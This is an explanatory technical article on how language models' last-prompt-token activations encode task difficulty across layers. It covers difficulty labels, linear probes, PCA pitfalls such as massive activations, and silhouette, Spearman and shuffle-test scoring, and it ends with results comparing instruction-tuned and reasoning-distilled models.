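# How Language Models Represent Task Difficulty Across Layers: Principal Components of Last-Token Activations

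## Layers, last-token activations and difficulty labels

A large language model turns a question into long lists of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer before it produces the first word of an answer. Research on task difficulty asks whether these activations already differ between easy and hard questions, and at which layer the difference appears. If the activations can predict that a model will probably fail, software can send the question to a stronger model instead. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster et al., 2026) used this idea to match the accuracy of its best single model on a set of competition problems at up to 70% lower cost. The research may also help explain why models that reason at length often produce pages of working for simple sums. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu et al., 2025) found a possible cause. Easy and hard puzzles separated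 more clearly with depth in ordinary instruction-tuned models, but were hard to tell apart in models trained on long reasoning. That result depends on the choice of activations and models, and on the definition of difficulty.

### Tokens, layers and the last prompt token

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or special markers. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 layers and uses 3,584 numbers per token. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector that came in:

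$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + u_i^{\ell}$$

Here $i$ is the token's position in the text, $\ell$ is the layer, $u$ is the update, and $h_i^{\ell}$ is the token's activation at layer $\ell$, which many papers call a hidden state. Each layer adds to this vector, so whatever an early layer contributes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

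The update combines a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector on its own, with attention, which brings in information from other tokens. Only attention lets one token affect another's vector. In these models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, because a model learning to predict the next token must not see that token. The activation on the first word of a puzzle is therefore the same however the puzzle continues, and only the last token's activation can draw on the whole question. The model also uses that token's final-layer activation to choose the first token of its reply. For these reasons, researchers usually study the last prompt token, where the model has received the whole prompt but has not begun to answer.

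That means the last token's activations could summarize the question, but they don't have to. When the model generates its answer, each new token can attend to every position in the prompt, so the entire question doesn't need to be packed into a single vector. Experiments are needed to determine whether the last token's activations contain any information about difficulty.

### Instruction-tuned and reasoning-distilled models

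Both kinds of model begin as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is then trained to follow requests, while a reasoning-distilled model is trained on the output of a stronger model. The best-known stronger model is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and fixed rules reward correct answers. During such training the model began to stop, recheck its reasoning and start again, once writing of an "aha moment". DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller models on reasoning that R1 had written, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes as distilling the larger model's reasoning patterns into small ones. The small models learned by imitation, with no reinforcement learning of their own.

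The difference is plain on the page. Yang and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same question about a binomial expansion. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B opened with "To find the coefficient of" and went straight to the binomial theorem. Its distilled counterpart opened with "Okay, so I need to find", and later stopped to check its own steps. They call the distilled models "aha" models and the others "no-aha" models, and they compared four pairs:

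| Instruction-tuned ("no-aha") | Reasoning-distilled ("aha") |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |

The two models in each row were trained separately from the same base model. Yang and colleagues avoided the base models themselves because a model without instruction training may not follow the question at all. That is reasonable, but it means that a difference between the two columns could come from the distillation, the instruction tuning, or both.

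### Where the prompt ends

Software wraps the user's question in a chat template, a fixed set of tokens that mark whose turn it is, and this template determines the last prompt token. In Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, the question is followed by markers that close the user's turn and open the next one, then the word "assistant" and a line break. In the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, it is followed by an assistant marker, an opening "think" tag and a line break. These models write their reasoning after the "think" tag, then close the tag before giving the final answer.

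For a given model, the last prompt token is the same line break for every question. It enters the first layer as the same vector each time, so if its activation later differs between an easy puzzle and a hard one, attention must have carried the difference over from earlier tokens.

The template is more of a problem when comparing models. At the last token, the instruction-tuned model is about to start its answer, while the distilled model is about to start the reasoning that precedes its answer. Each model uses that token's activation to pick its next word, so the activations in the table's two columns serve different purposes, especially in the final layers.

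### Four kinds of difficulty label

To say that hard problems lie in one region of activation space, a researcher needs to know which problems are hard. The activations can't provide this information, so researchers label each problem's difficulty. They have four main ways to do this.

**Puzzle size.** The simplest labels come from puzzles that a program can generate at any size. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver must work out which each person is. Yang and colleagues give an example with three people. Penelope says that David is a knight if and only if he is a knave. David says that Zoey is a knave if and only if she is a knight. Zoey says that if Penelope is a knave, then David is a knave. Nobody can be both a knight and a knave, so Penelope's statement is false and she is a knave. David's statement is false for the same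 reason, so he is a knave too. Zoey's statement is therefore true, so she is a knight.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, write the puzzle as a logical formula. Let $B_i$ stand for "person $i$ is a knight" and $S_i$ for that person's statement. In a solution the two must match for each of the $N$ people, either both true or both false:

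$$B_i \Leftrightarrow S_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } N$$

Each added person doubles the number of possible assignments, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight. Models were less accurate on the larger puzzles. Excluding OpenAI's o1, no model that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 solved more than 70% of two-person puzzles or more than 11% of eight-person ones.

The second puzzle is Countdown, in which the solver combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target, using each number only once. With 2, 26 and 38 and a target of 90, the answer is 2 × 26 + 38. The difficulty label is how many numbers the solver is given. Countdown puzzles involve much less reading than Knights and Knaves puzzles and require more trial and error.

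Size is objective and easy to compute, and freshly generated puzzles are unlikely to be in a model's training data. But size is a crude measure of difficulty. Penelope's puzzle is quick to solve because two of its three statements contradict themselves, while another three-person puzzle may require working through several cases, yet both get the label 3. Puzzles with more people also have longer prompts, so size is confounded with prompt length.

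**Human difficulty ratings.** *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) collects 12,500 problems from American school competitions and gives each a level from 1 to 5. The levels follow Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. Within each subject, such as geometry, the problems people find easiest are level 1 and the hardest are level 5. The first few questions of the AMC 8, a contest for middle-school pupils, are often level 1. Problems from the AIME, a much harder invitational exam, are level 5.

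AoPS also has a finer scale for competitions, from 1 to 10. *Less is More Tokens* (2025) uses a version of it as a grading prompt, in which AIME problems range from level 3 to 6 and high-level Olympiad questions reach 8. The same AIME problem can be at the top level in MATH and a middle level on the 10-point scale, so levels from the two scales can't be compared.

DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems at levels 3 to 9, uses the longer scale. Finding the side that minimizes the area of a square set against a line and a parabola is level 6, and a question about the largest family of non-isomorphic projective planes on the natural numbers is level 9. To label the problems, He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepMath-103K*, gave the AoPS guidelines, which people wrote, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, had it rate each problem six times and averaged the ratings. Lee, Yin and colleagues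 (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, mistakenly describe these labels as human annotation. He and colleagues list the use of a language model to apply the scale as a possible source of bias. *DeepVision-103K* (2026) also points out that a standard defined by people need not match what models find hard.

The labels do carry information, since Lee and colleagues found that the accuracy of several models falls as the DeepMath level rises. However, the easier problems come from a different source. To build the dataset, He and colleagues kept only problems rated 5 or above from their own pool, which was mostly informal forum discussion that they rewrote as questions, and then added 8,000 problems at levels 3 to 5 from another collection. A method that tells level 3 from level 9 might therefore be partly detecting the difference in source.

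**Human success rates.** A rating is somebody's opinion. A success rate records what happened when people tried. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, built a set called E2H-AMC from nearly 4,000 competition problems for which the organisers publish the share of students who got each one right. Raw percentages would mislead, because the pupils who sit the AMC 8 are not the ones who enter the Harvard-MIT tournament. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the students and the difficulty of the problem separately. In its one-parameter form,

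$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the student's ability and $b$ is the problem's difficulty. When the two are equal, the student has an even chance. A student one unit above the problem solves it 73% of the time, and a student two units below it solves it 12% of the time. Many of the original questions were multiple choice, so Ding and colleagues fitted a version with a floor $c$ for lucky guesses, $c + (1-c)/(1+e^{-(\theta-b)})$, and then rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1. They had to assume that the students who enter a given contest are equally able from year to year.

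The difficulty scores look sensible. Finding how many cupcakes two people can frost together in five minutes, if one takes 20 seconds per cupcake and the other takes 30, scores 0.134. Finding the greatest number of distinct integers in a 16 × 16 table, if each row and column has at most four different integers, scores 0.784. Ding and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge which of two questions was harder, and its judgments agreed poorly with people's on science and commonsense questions. This is a reason for some caution about model-made ratings like DeepMath's, but only a mild one, because the judge and the subject matter were different.

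**The model's own success rate.** The last kind of label drops the human reference altogether. Models usually pick each token with some randomness, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Lugoloobi and colleagues let a model answer a question $K$ times and take the fraction it gets right:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[\text{answer } k \text{ is correct}]$$

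Thirty-five correct answers out of fifty give 0.7. Unlike on the other scales, higher values mean easier problems, and the precision depends on the number of attempts, $K$. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 50 attempts for the small Qwen-based models, which gives a standard error of about 0.07 on a problem the model solves half the time. For the larger GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, they were limited to 5, which raises that error to about 0.22. Each label also applies only to one model under one set of conditions. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, solves more problems when it is set to reason for longer, which changes its labels.

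The labels for GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, are an in-between case. Ding and colleagues had no student records, so they fitted item response theory to the leaderboard results of many language models. The labels therefore measure how hard a problem is for models in general rather than for the model under study. This distinction matters because activations predict some kinds of label much better than others.

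### Linear probes

A model's written answers can't settle whether its activations contain difficulty. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) puts the general point, information may sit in the hidden states without reaching the output. The standard tool for finding it is a linear probe, a very simple model that predicts a label from an activation. Lee and colleagues use the form

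$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the activation of the last prompt token, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant (unrelated to the $b$ of item response theory) and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted difficulty. They choose $w$ and $b$ to make the average squared gap between predicted and actual labels as small as possible. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the prediction depends only on how far along that direction the activation lies. The language model itself stays untouched.

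A probe has thousands of weights and often only a few hundred training examples, so it can fit even random labels perfectly. It therefore has to be judged on problems it hasn't seen. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) took 500 problems per dataset, trained each probe on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every problem had been in the test set. They scored the probes by Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and runs from −1 to 1.

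They repeated this for 60 models, at every layer and at each template token after the question, which also tested the practice of reading only the last token. That practice is mostly sound, since the best probes were typically at the final token and in the middle layers. On programming problems, half of the best probes were at the final token and the rest were within the last five tokens. On mathematics problems, the best positions ranged over the last sixteen tokens, so a weak signal at the final token doesn't rule out a stronger one slightly earlier in the template.

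## Projecting each layer onto principal components and scoring the clusters

A linear probe uses the difficulty labels to search thousands of directions for one that predicts them. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations differ most, without using the labels. The researcher then plots the problems along these directions, colours them by difficulty, and looks for a pattern. Easy and hard problems separate in the plot only if difficulty, or something correlated with it, is among the largest differences between the activations at that layer.

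### From activations to a plot

Take a set of $N$ problems and a model whose activations hold $d$ numbers each.

1. Run the model on every problem and save the activation of the last prompt token at layer $\ell$. Call it $h_n$ for problem $n$.
2. Compute the average activation $\mu$ and subtract it from each one, $x_n = h_n - \mu$. This is centring.
3. Write the centred activations as the rows of a matrix $X$ and compute the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together: $C = \frac{1}{N-1}X^\top X$.
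4. Find the directions $v_k$ of length 1 that satisfy $C v_k = \lambda_k v_k$, and order them from the largest $\lambda$ to the smallest. These are the principal components.
5. Compute each problem's position on the first two, $z_{n,1} = x_n \cdot v_1$ and $z_{n,2} = x_n \cdot v_2$.
6. Plot one dot per problem and colour it by difficulty label.
7. Move to the next layer and start again.

The first component, PC1, is the direction along which the points have the greatest variance, and $\lambda_1$ is that variance. PC2 has the greatest variance of all directions at right angles to PC1, and each later component is defined the same way, at right angles to all the earlier ones. Software usually avoids computing the covariance matrix, which would have almost 13 million entries for Qwen2.5-7B, and instead computes the singular value decomposition of the data, $X = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of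 $V$ are the principal components, and $\lambda_k = \sigma_k^2/(N-1)$, where $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th entry on the diagonal of $\Sigma$. Five hundred problems give at most 499 components with nonzero variance, regardless of how many dimensions the activations have.

The share of variance that component $k$ explains is

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

If three components have variances of 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and a plot of the first two leaves out 10% of the variation. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) adds up the shares and counts how many components it takes to reach a threshold such as 98%. Both numbers describe how much of the variation a two-dimensional plot keeps, but they don't measure difficulty, since a component can explain 90% of the variance and be the same for easy and hard problems. *Understanding AI from the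 Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, calls PCA fast and stable but warns that variance is a poor guide to the information of interest. It also notes that PCA forces its directions to be at right angles, while the features inside a model often overlap. In recent benchmarks, PCA did worse than most baselines at detecting concepts and at steering. A direction that a probe reads well may have too little variance to appear in the plot.

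### Where the layer-by-layer plot comes from

Yang and colleagues modelled their plots on those in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), which they cite as Rimsky et al. (2024). That paper was about changing a model's behaviour, and it used the plots only to check whether a dataset was likely to yield a useful steering direction. Each item was a multiple-choice question with the answer letter already filled in, once with the letter that showed a behaviour such as refusal and once with the letter that showed its opposite. Panickssery and colleagues used PCA to project the activations at the answer letter.

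The activations always clustered by whether the letter was A or B, which is of no interest. From about a third of the way through the layers, they also clustered by behaviour, and this clustering often appeared quite suddenly. In Llama 2 7B Chat, activations for the refusal dataset showed no clustering by behaviour at layer 9 but were visibly clustered at layer 10.

The design only partly carries over to difficulty. The two prompts in a pair were identical except for one letter, so few other differences could affect the top components. There are no such pairs for difficulty, since an eight-person Knights and Knaves puzzle also differs from a two-person one in length, names and statements. Any of these may dominate PC1 or PC2. The behaviours also came in two opposite kinds, which can form two clusters, while difficulty comes in levels, and neighbouring levels may well overlap.

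In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a vector to a model's activations at one of ten positions in a prompt and asked the model to name the position. They then plotted the activations at the final prompt token on their principal components. In each of three models, the activations for the ten positions largely overlapped at one layer and formed distinct clusters at the next, which was layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B. To score the clusters, they had an algorithm group the activations without labels, matched the groups to positions on one set of trials, and measured the accuracy on another, where guessing would give 10%. They also replaced the outputs of individual attention heads at the layer where the clusters formed, and found one or two heads whose replacement sharply reduced the model's accuracy at naming the position.

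### Pooling, fitting and flipping

The same activations can give quite different plots, depending on choices that a figure caption may not mention.

Pooling tasks is probably the choice that most affects whether PCA reveals difficulty. Yang and colleagues remark that activations always separate by task, which is unsurprising when one task is logic puzzles about liars and the other is arithmetic. If equal numbers of problems from two tasks go into one PCA and the task averages lie a distance $D$ apart, the gap alone contributes $D^2/4$ to the variance along the line between them. If the averages are 10 units apart and difficulty contributes a variance of 1, the gap contributes 25. PC1 then separates the tasks, and difficulty can at best appear on PC2. Yang and colleagues computed their cluster scores on PC2 alone. This makes sense if PC1 separates the tasks, but PC2 is only the direction of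 greatest remaining variance, which could reflect prompt length instead of difficulty.

Running PCA on each task separately removes the gap between tasks, and difficulty may then move up to PC1. A compromise is to subtract each task's average before pooling. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers a similar option for contrasting pairs, subtracting the midpoint of each pair to cancel out whatever the two prompts share.

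Most work fits the principal components separately at each layer. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), for example, does this at layers 0, 12, 18 and 33 of its model. Each layer then gets the two-dimensional view that keeps the most variance, but PC2 at layer 10 and PC2 at layer 20 are different directions and may reflect different properties of the problems. Suppose that difficulty lies along PC2 with a variance of 5 and prompt length lies along PC3 with a variance of 4. If the variance of length grows to 6 at the next layer, length becomes PC2 and difficulty becomes PC3. Difficulty will then be harder to see in a plot of PC1 and PC2, even though it is as distinct in the activations as before.

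Fitting the components once for all layers would let the late layers dominate the fit and make the largest difference in the data the one between layers, because activations generally grow with depth, as Panickssery and colleagues point out. One could instead fit at one layer and project the others onto its axes, but that works only to the extent that directions persist across layers. The steering directions that Panickssery and colleagues extracted were similar at neighbouring layers and less so at distant ones, though the similarity fell more slowly in the second half of the model. A direction from layer 13 still changed the model's behaviour when they added it at other layers, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17.

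Finally, the sign of a component is arbitrary. If $v$ satisfies the equation in step 4, so does $-v$, and the software may return either. Hard problems may therefore appear on the left at layer 12 and on the right at layer 13 only because the sign flipped. *EasySteer* reverses a direction when the positive examples have the lower average projection. Reversing a component whenever the hard problems have the lower average projection would similarly align the difficulty plots across layers. The scale of the axes can also mislead, since points may spread out in deeper layers only because activations are larger overall.

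### A few very large coordinates

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so PCA gives much more weight to a coordinate with large deviations. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and 3,000 others have a standard deviation of 1, the first accounts for 10,000 of the 13,000 units of variance, and PC1 will point almost exactly along it.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a handful of values in a language model can be thousands of times larger than the rest. They count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. That model's massive values always occurred in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant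 until layer 30. Setting four of them to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text, but setting them to their average did no harm. The model therefore depends on them as constants, and they carry little information about the particular input.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured what this does to PCA. In the middle layers of ten models, PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. They also refitted PCA after leaving out certain tokens:

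| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Without special tokens as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In Llama the effect comes almost entirely from the first token, while in Qwen2.5 other tokens contribute too. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) likewise found activation values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such large values, one or two components explained 50 to 90% of the variance at the affected layers, while other models needed hundreds. That variance held little information. In Qwen2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan could predict only 4% of the variation in the model's uncertainty about the next token from PC1, but 68% from the activations with PC1 removed.

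These percentages don't automatically apply to difficulty plots, because they come from running text, where PC1 mostly contrasts a few extreme tokens with all the others. A difficulty plot uses only one token per prompt, the final line break. If that token never has massive values, they don't affect the plot. If it always has them, centring removes their mean, but the remaining variation may still be large. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest values varied across inputs with standard deviations of 141 and 83, compared with 0.6 at most for the ordinary positions that Sun and colleagues list. If the last token's values varied this much, two of its 4,096 coordinates would hold about 95% of the variance.

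A third case would be the most misleading. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate at the input to one feed-forward network determines whether a token develops massive values. If that coordinate were close to the threshold at the last prompt token, some prompts would cross it and others wouldn't, and the plot would split into two distinct clusters for a reason that might have nothing to do with difficulty.

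The effect also changes with depth. In Pythia-160M, a small model with 12 layers, Delisle and Tan found that PC1's share of the variance rose from 5% at the input to 93% at layer 3, stayed near that level through layer 7, and fell to 45% at layer 10. In untrained copies of the model, it was about 5% throughout. So the top components of a trained model can change between early, middle and late layers even on ordinary encyclopedia text with no difficulty levels.

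*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) identifies last-layer coordinates that are extreme for at least half of all inputs. There are 12 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 38 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In most of the models studied, these coordinates push the prediction towards very common words. A last-token plot at the final layer may therefore largely reflect which word the model will write next.

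Older models had the same trouble. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called such coordinates "rogue dimensions" and found that between one and five of them dominated the usual measures of similarity, including Euclidean distance. Subtracting the average helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue coordinates varied too much. What worked best was standardizing, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

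$$z_j = \frac{h_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

After that, the models' word similarities agreed better with human judgments in almost every layer, and the apparent decline in quality that earlier work had reported towards the last layers largely disappeared. This is a useful precedent for anyone whose difficulty clusters blur in deeper layers.

Standardizing gives a coordinate that barely varies the same weight as one that varies a lot, and some of the low-variance coordinates may be noise. Two papers use gentler checks. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) clips the five most variable coordinates at three standard deviations and tests whether the result survives. High-variance coordinates were a moderate problem in its sample, where the largest held about 9% of the variance on average. *Falsehood and Impossibility* checks whether PC1 just tracks the overall length of the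 activation vector, then repeats the PCA with every vector scaled to length 1. A difficulty pattern that appears in both the raw and standardized plots is much more convincing than one that depends on a particular preprocessing choice.

### The silhouette score

Judging clusters by eye across 28 layers is unreliable, so researchers put a number on them. Yang and colleagues used the silhouette score. For one problem, let $a$ be its average distance to the other problems of the same level. Then take its average distance to the problems of each other level, and let $b$ be the smallest of these. The problem's silhouette is

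$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the score for the whole plot is the mean over all problems. *Representation choice shapes the interpretation of protein conformational dynamics* (2026) gives the standard reading: near +1 a point fits its own cluster well, near 0 it lies on a boundary, and below 0 it may belong to a different cluster. That last reading assumes that an algorithm made the clusters. Difficulty labels come from outside, so a negative value doesn't mean that a problem has the wrong label. It means only that the problem's activation lies closer, on average, to those of another level.

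An example on a single axis shows how the score behaves. Six problems are spread over three difficulty levels, with level 1 at positions 0 and 2, level 2 at 1 and 3, and level 3 at 2 and 4. Each level is one unit higher than the previous one.

| Level | Position | $a$ | $b$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
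| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Position and level have a correlation of 0.63, so the activations have some structure even though the mean silhouette is −0.33. The silhouette is low because it compares each level with its nearest neighbour, and neighbouring levels overlap in a gradual progression. It also doesn't take the order of the levels into account, so swapping the names "level 1" and "level 3" would leave every number in the table unchanged. A model could therefore arrange problems quite faithfully from easy to hard and still get a silhouette at or below zero.

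The silhouette also depends on sample size. If each of the six spots held a hundred problems instead of one, most of the other points in a point's cluster would be close to it, and the silhouette would rise to about 0.16 while the correlation stayed at 0.63. Silhouette scores from sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

Silhouette scores computed in different spaces are not comparable. Suppose two groups have random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 3,584 coordinates, and their averages lie 5 apart along one direction. Along that direction the groups hardly overlap, and the silhouette is roughly 0.75. Over all the coordinates it is about 0.002, because noise accounts for almost all of the distance between any two points. *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2025), a study of expressions such as "uh-huh",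 reports silhouettes both in the full space and after reduction to 100 components, which is good practice.

A high silhouette score shows that clusters are well separated, but they can still vary along the same directions. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attached a second network to a language model to pass it a set of vectors, and tested whether those vectors had different functions. On Countdown puzzles with four numbers, the vectors formed clear clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.45. But the main directions of variation for one vector captured on average 94% of the variance of another, so the clusters varied along much the same directions despite lying in different places.

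Scoring the same points under a rival set of labels also helps. *LASA* (2026), a study of safety across languages, computes two silhouette scores at every layer, one for activations grouped by language and one for activations grouped by meaning. A difficulty study could likewise compare grouping by difficulty with grouping by prompt length. If length gave the higher score at every layer, the evidence for a difficulty cluster would be doubtful.

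### Rank correlation and AUROC

For labels that come in order, the Spearman correlation between position and level is a more natural score. In the six-problem example it is 0.61. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs two groups. It is the chance that a random hard problem has a higher position $z$ than a random easy one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(z_{\text{hard}} > z_{\text{easy}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(z_{\text{hard}} = z_{\text{easy}})$$

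Comparing level 3 with level 1 gives four pairs. The hard problem lies further along in three of them and ties in one, so the AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.88.

The opposite arrangement is possible too. Put four levels in tight pairs, but in the wrong order:

| Arrangement | Silhouette | Spearman | AUROC, top level against bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered but overlapping: levels 1–3 at {0, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} | −0.33 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
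| Tight but out of order: levels 1–4 at {20, 21}, {0, 1}, {30, 31}, {10, 11} | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A plot of the second row would show four separate clusters, but it would not show that the model places harder problems further along the component. The AUROC of 0 means that the component separates the two extreme levels perfectly, but in reverse order. Since the sign of a component is arbitrary, an AUROC of 0 is as good as 1, and a Spearman correlation of −0.6 is as good as 0.6. A researcher should fix the sign on one set of problems and measure the score on another, because flipping the axis after seeing the score guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.5 even for noise.

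AUROC depends on where the researcher draws the line between easy and hard. Leaving out the middle levels, as in the example, makes the two groups easier to separate and raises the score. Spearman correlation uses every level but misses patterns that rise and then fall, such as when medium problems lie at one end of the axis and easy and hard ones lie together at the other. The silhouette score could partly detect this pattern. Of the three, Spearman correlation is the best single measure of whether a model represents difficulty as a matter of degree.

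### Is a small score different from zero?

The silhouettes that Yang and colleagues report for difficulty all lie within 0.05 of zero. Whether such numbers mean anything depends on what the same plot would give if difficulty had no connection with position, and a shuffling test measures exactly that:

1. Compute the silhouette with the real labels.
2. Deal the same labels out to the problems at random, leaving the points where they are, and compute it again.
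3. Repeat $M$ times, say 10,000.
4. Count how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one.

The p-value, as *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (2026) writes it in a study of knotted-cord records, is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled} \geq \text{real}\}}{M + 1}$$

With 1,000 shuffles of the labels, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't need to be refit after each shuffle.

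The six-problem example is small enough to list every case. There are 15 ways to divide six points into three pairs, and their average silhouette is −0.11. The chance score is below zero because $b$ is the smallest of the distances to the other levels, which pulls the silhouette down. The real grouping scores −0.33, the lowest of the 15, even though its levels form a perfectly regular progression. The Spearman correlation does better, but six points are too few to prove much, since 11 of the 90 ways to assign the levels give a correlation at least as high.

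The silhouette score expected by chance varies widely in studies from other fields. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) shuffled the labels of its groups of students and got an average silhouette of −0.12, against 0.32 for the real groups. That comparison favors the real groups too much, because groups derived from the data nearly always score higher than shuffled ones. *Cities cluster into growth regimes that propagate shocks* (2026) instead scrambled the data and reran its clustering algorithm each time, which gave a chance score of 0.05, against 0.27 for the real data. The khipu study also reran its algorithm on scrambled data and got an average chance score of 0.26, so its real score of 0.06 was below chance despite being positive. Difficulty labels don't come from the activations, so shuffling them is a fair test.

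Picking the best layer after looking at all of them can make the shuffle test misleading, because the highest of 28 noisy scores will usually look good. Each shuffle should therefore also go through all 28 layers and keep its highest score. Prompt length can also mislead, because shuffling breaks the link between position and everything that varies with difficulty, including length. A low p-value therefore doesn't show which of these the activations follow. Shuffling labels only among prompts of similar length helps, provided that such prompts exist at several difficulty levels.

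A score can also pass the shuffle test and still be tiny. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a difference of only 0.0056 that was well outside the range produced by 10,000 shuffles. With enough problems, a silhouette score of 0.01 could be just as clearly distinguishable from chance, even though the difficulty levels would overlap almost completely.

The bootstrap estimates how precise a score is, whereas shuffling tests whether there is a link. The researcher draws $N$ problems at random from the original $N$ with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They refit the PCA and compute the score on this sample, then repeat the whole process, perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores gives the 95% confidence interval. The study of backchannels and fillers used 1,000 resamples for its silhouette scores.

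The plain bootstrap biases silhouettes upward. When a problem appears twice in a resample, the two copies have the same label and are at distance zero from each other. This lowers $a$, the average distance to problems in the same level, by a fraction of about one over the number of problems in the level, and raises a silhouette near zero by about as much. With 100 problems per level, the error is roughly 0.01, which is as large as some of the scores. Leaving copies of the same problem out of $a$ avoids this error.

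To test whether clusters sharpen or blur with depth, the confidence interval should be computed for the difference between two layers' scores. Each resample should use the same problems for both layers, because unusual puzzles will affect both scores. Zero is not a special boundary for these scores, since their chance level can be negative. Coda-Forno and colleagues describe a rise from −0.05 to 0.019 on GSM8K as a "qualitative shift" because it crosses zero, but an interval around the rise of 0.07 would be better evidence than the change of sign.

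## Difficulty clusters in instruction-tuned and reasoning-distilled models

The idea that reasoning training makes difficulty levels less distinct in a model's activations comes from a comparison of instruction-tuned and reasoning-distilled models that Yang and colleagues published in April 2025. Their evidence is a set of PCA plots and eight silhouette scores. The scores move in opposite directions in the two kinds of model, but they are very close to zero and the design leaves many questions open. They establish only a difference along one axis and don't show that reasoning models represent easy problems as hard ones.

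### The plots and the scores

Yang and colleagues ran each model on the training sets of two puzzle families, Knights and Knaves and Countdown. At every layer they projected the last-token activations onto principal components and scored the difficulty levels on PC2. They report silhouettes for two of their four pairs:

| Model | Early score | Later score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | −0.0103 | 0.0067 (peak, layer 22) | +0.017 |
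| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | −0.0101 | 0.0103 (peak, layer 22) | +0.020 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.0053 (layer 2) | −0.0291 (layer 27) | −0.024 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.0071 (layer 2) | −0.045 (layer 27) | −0.052 |

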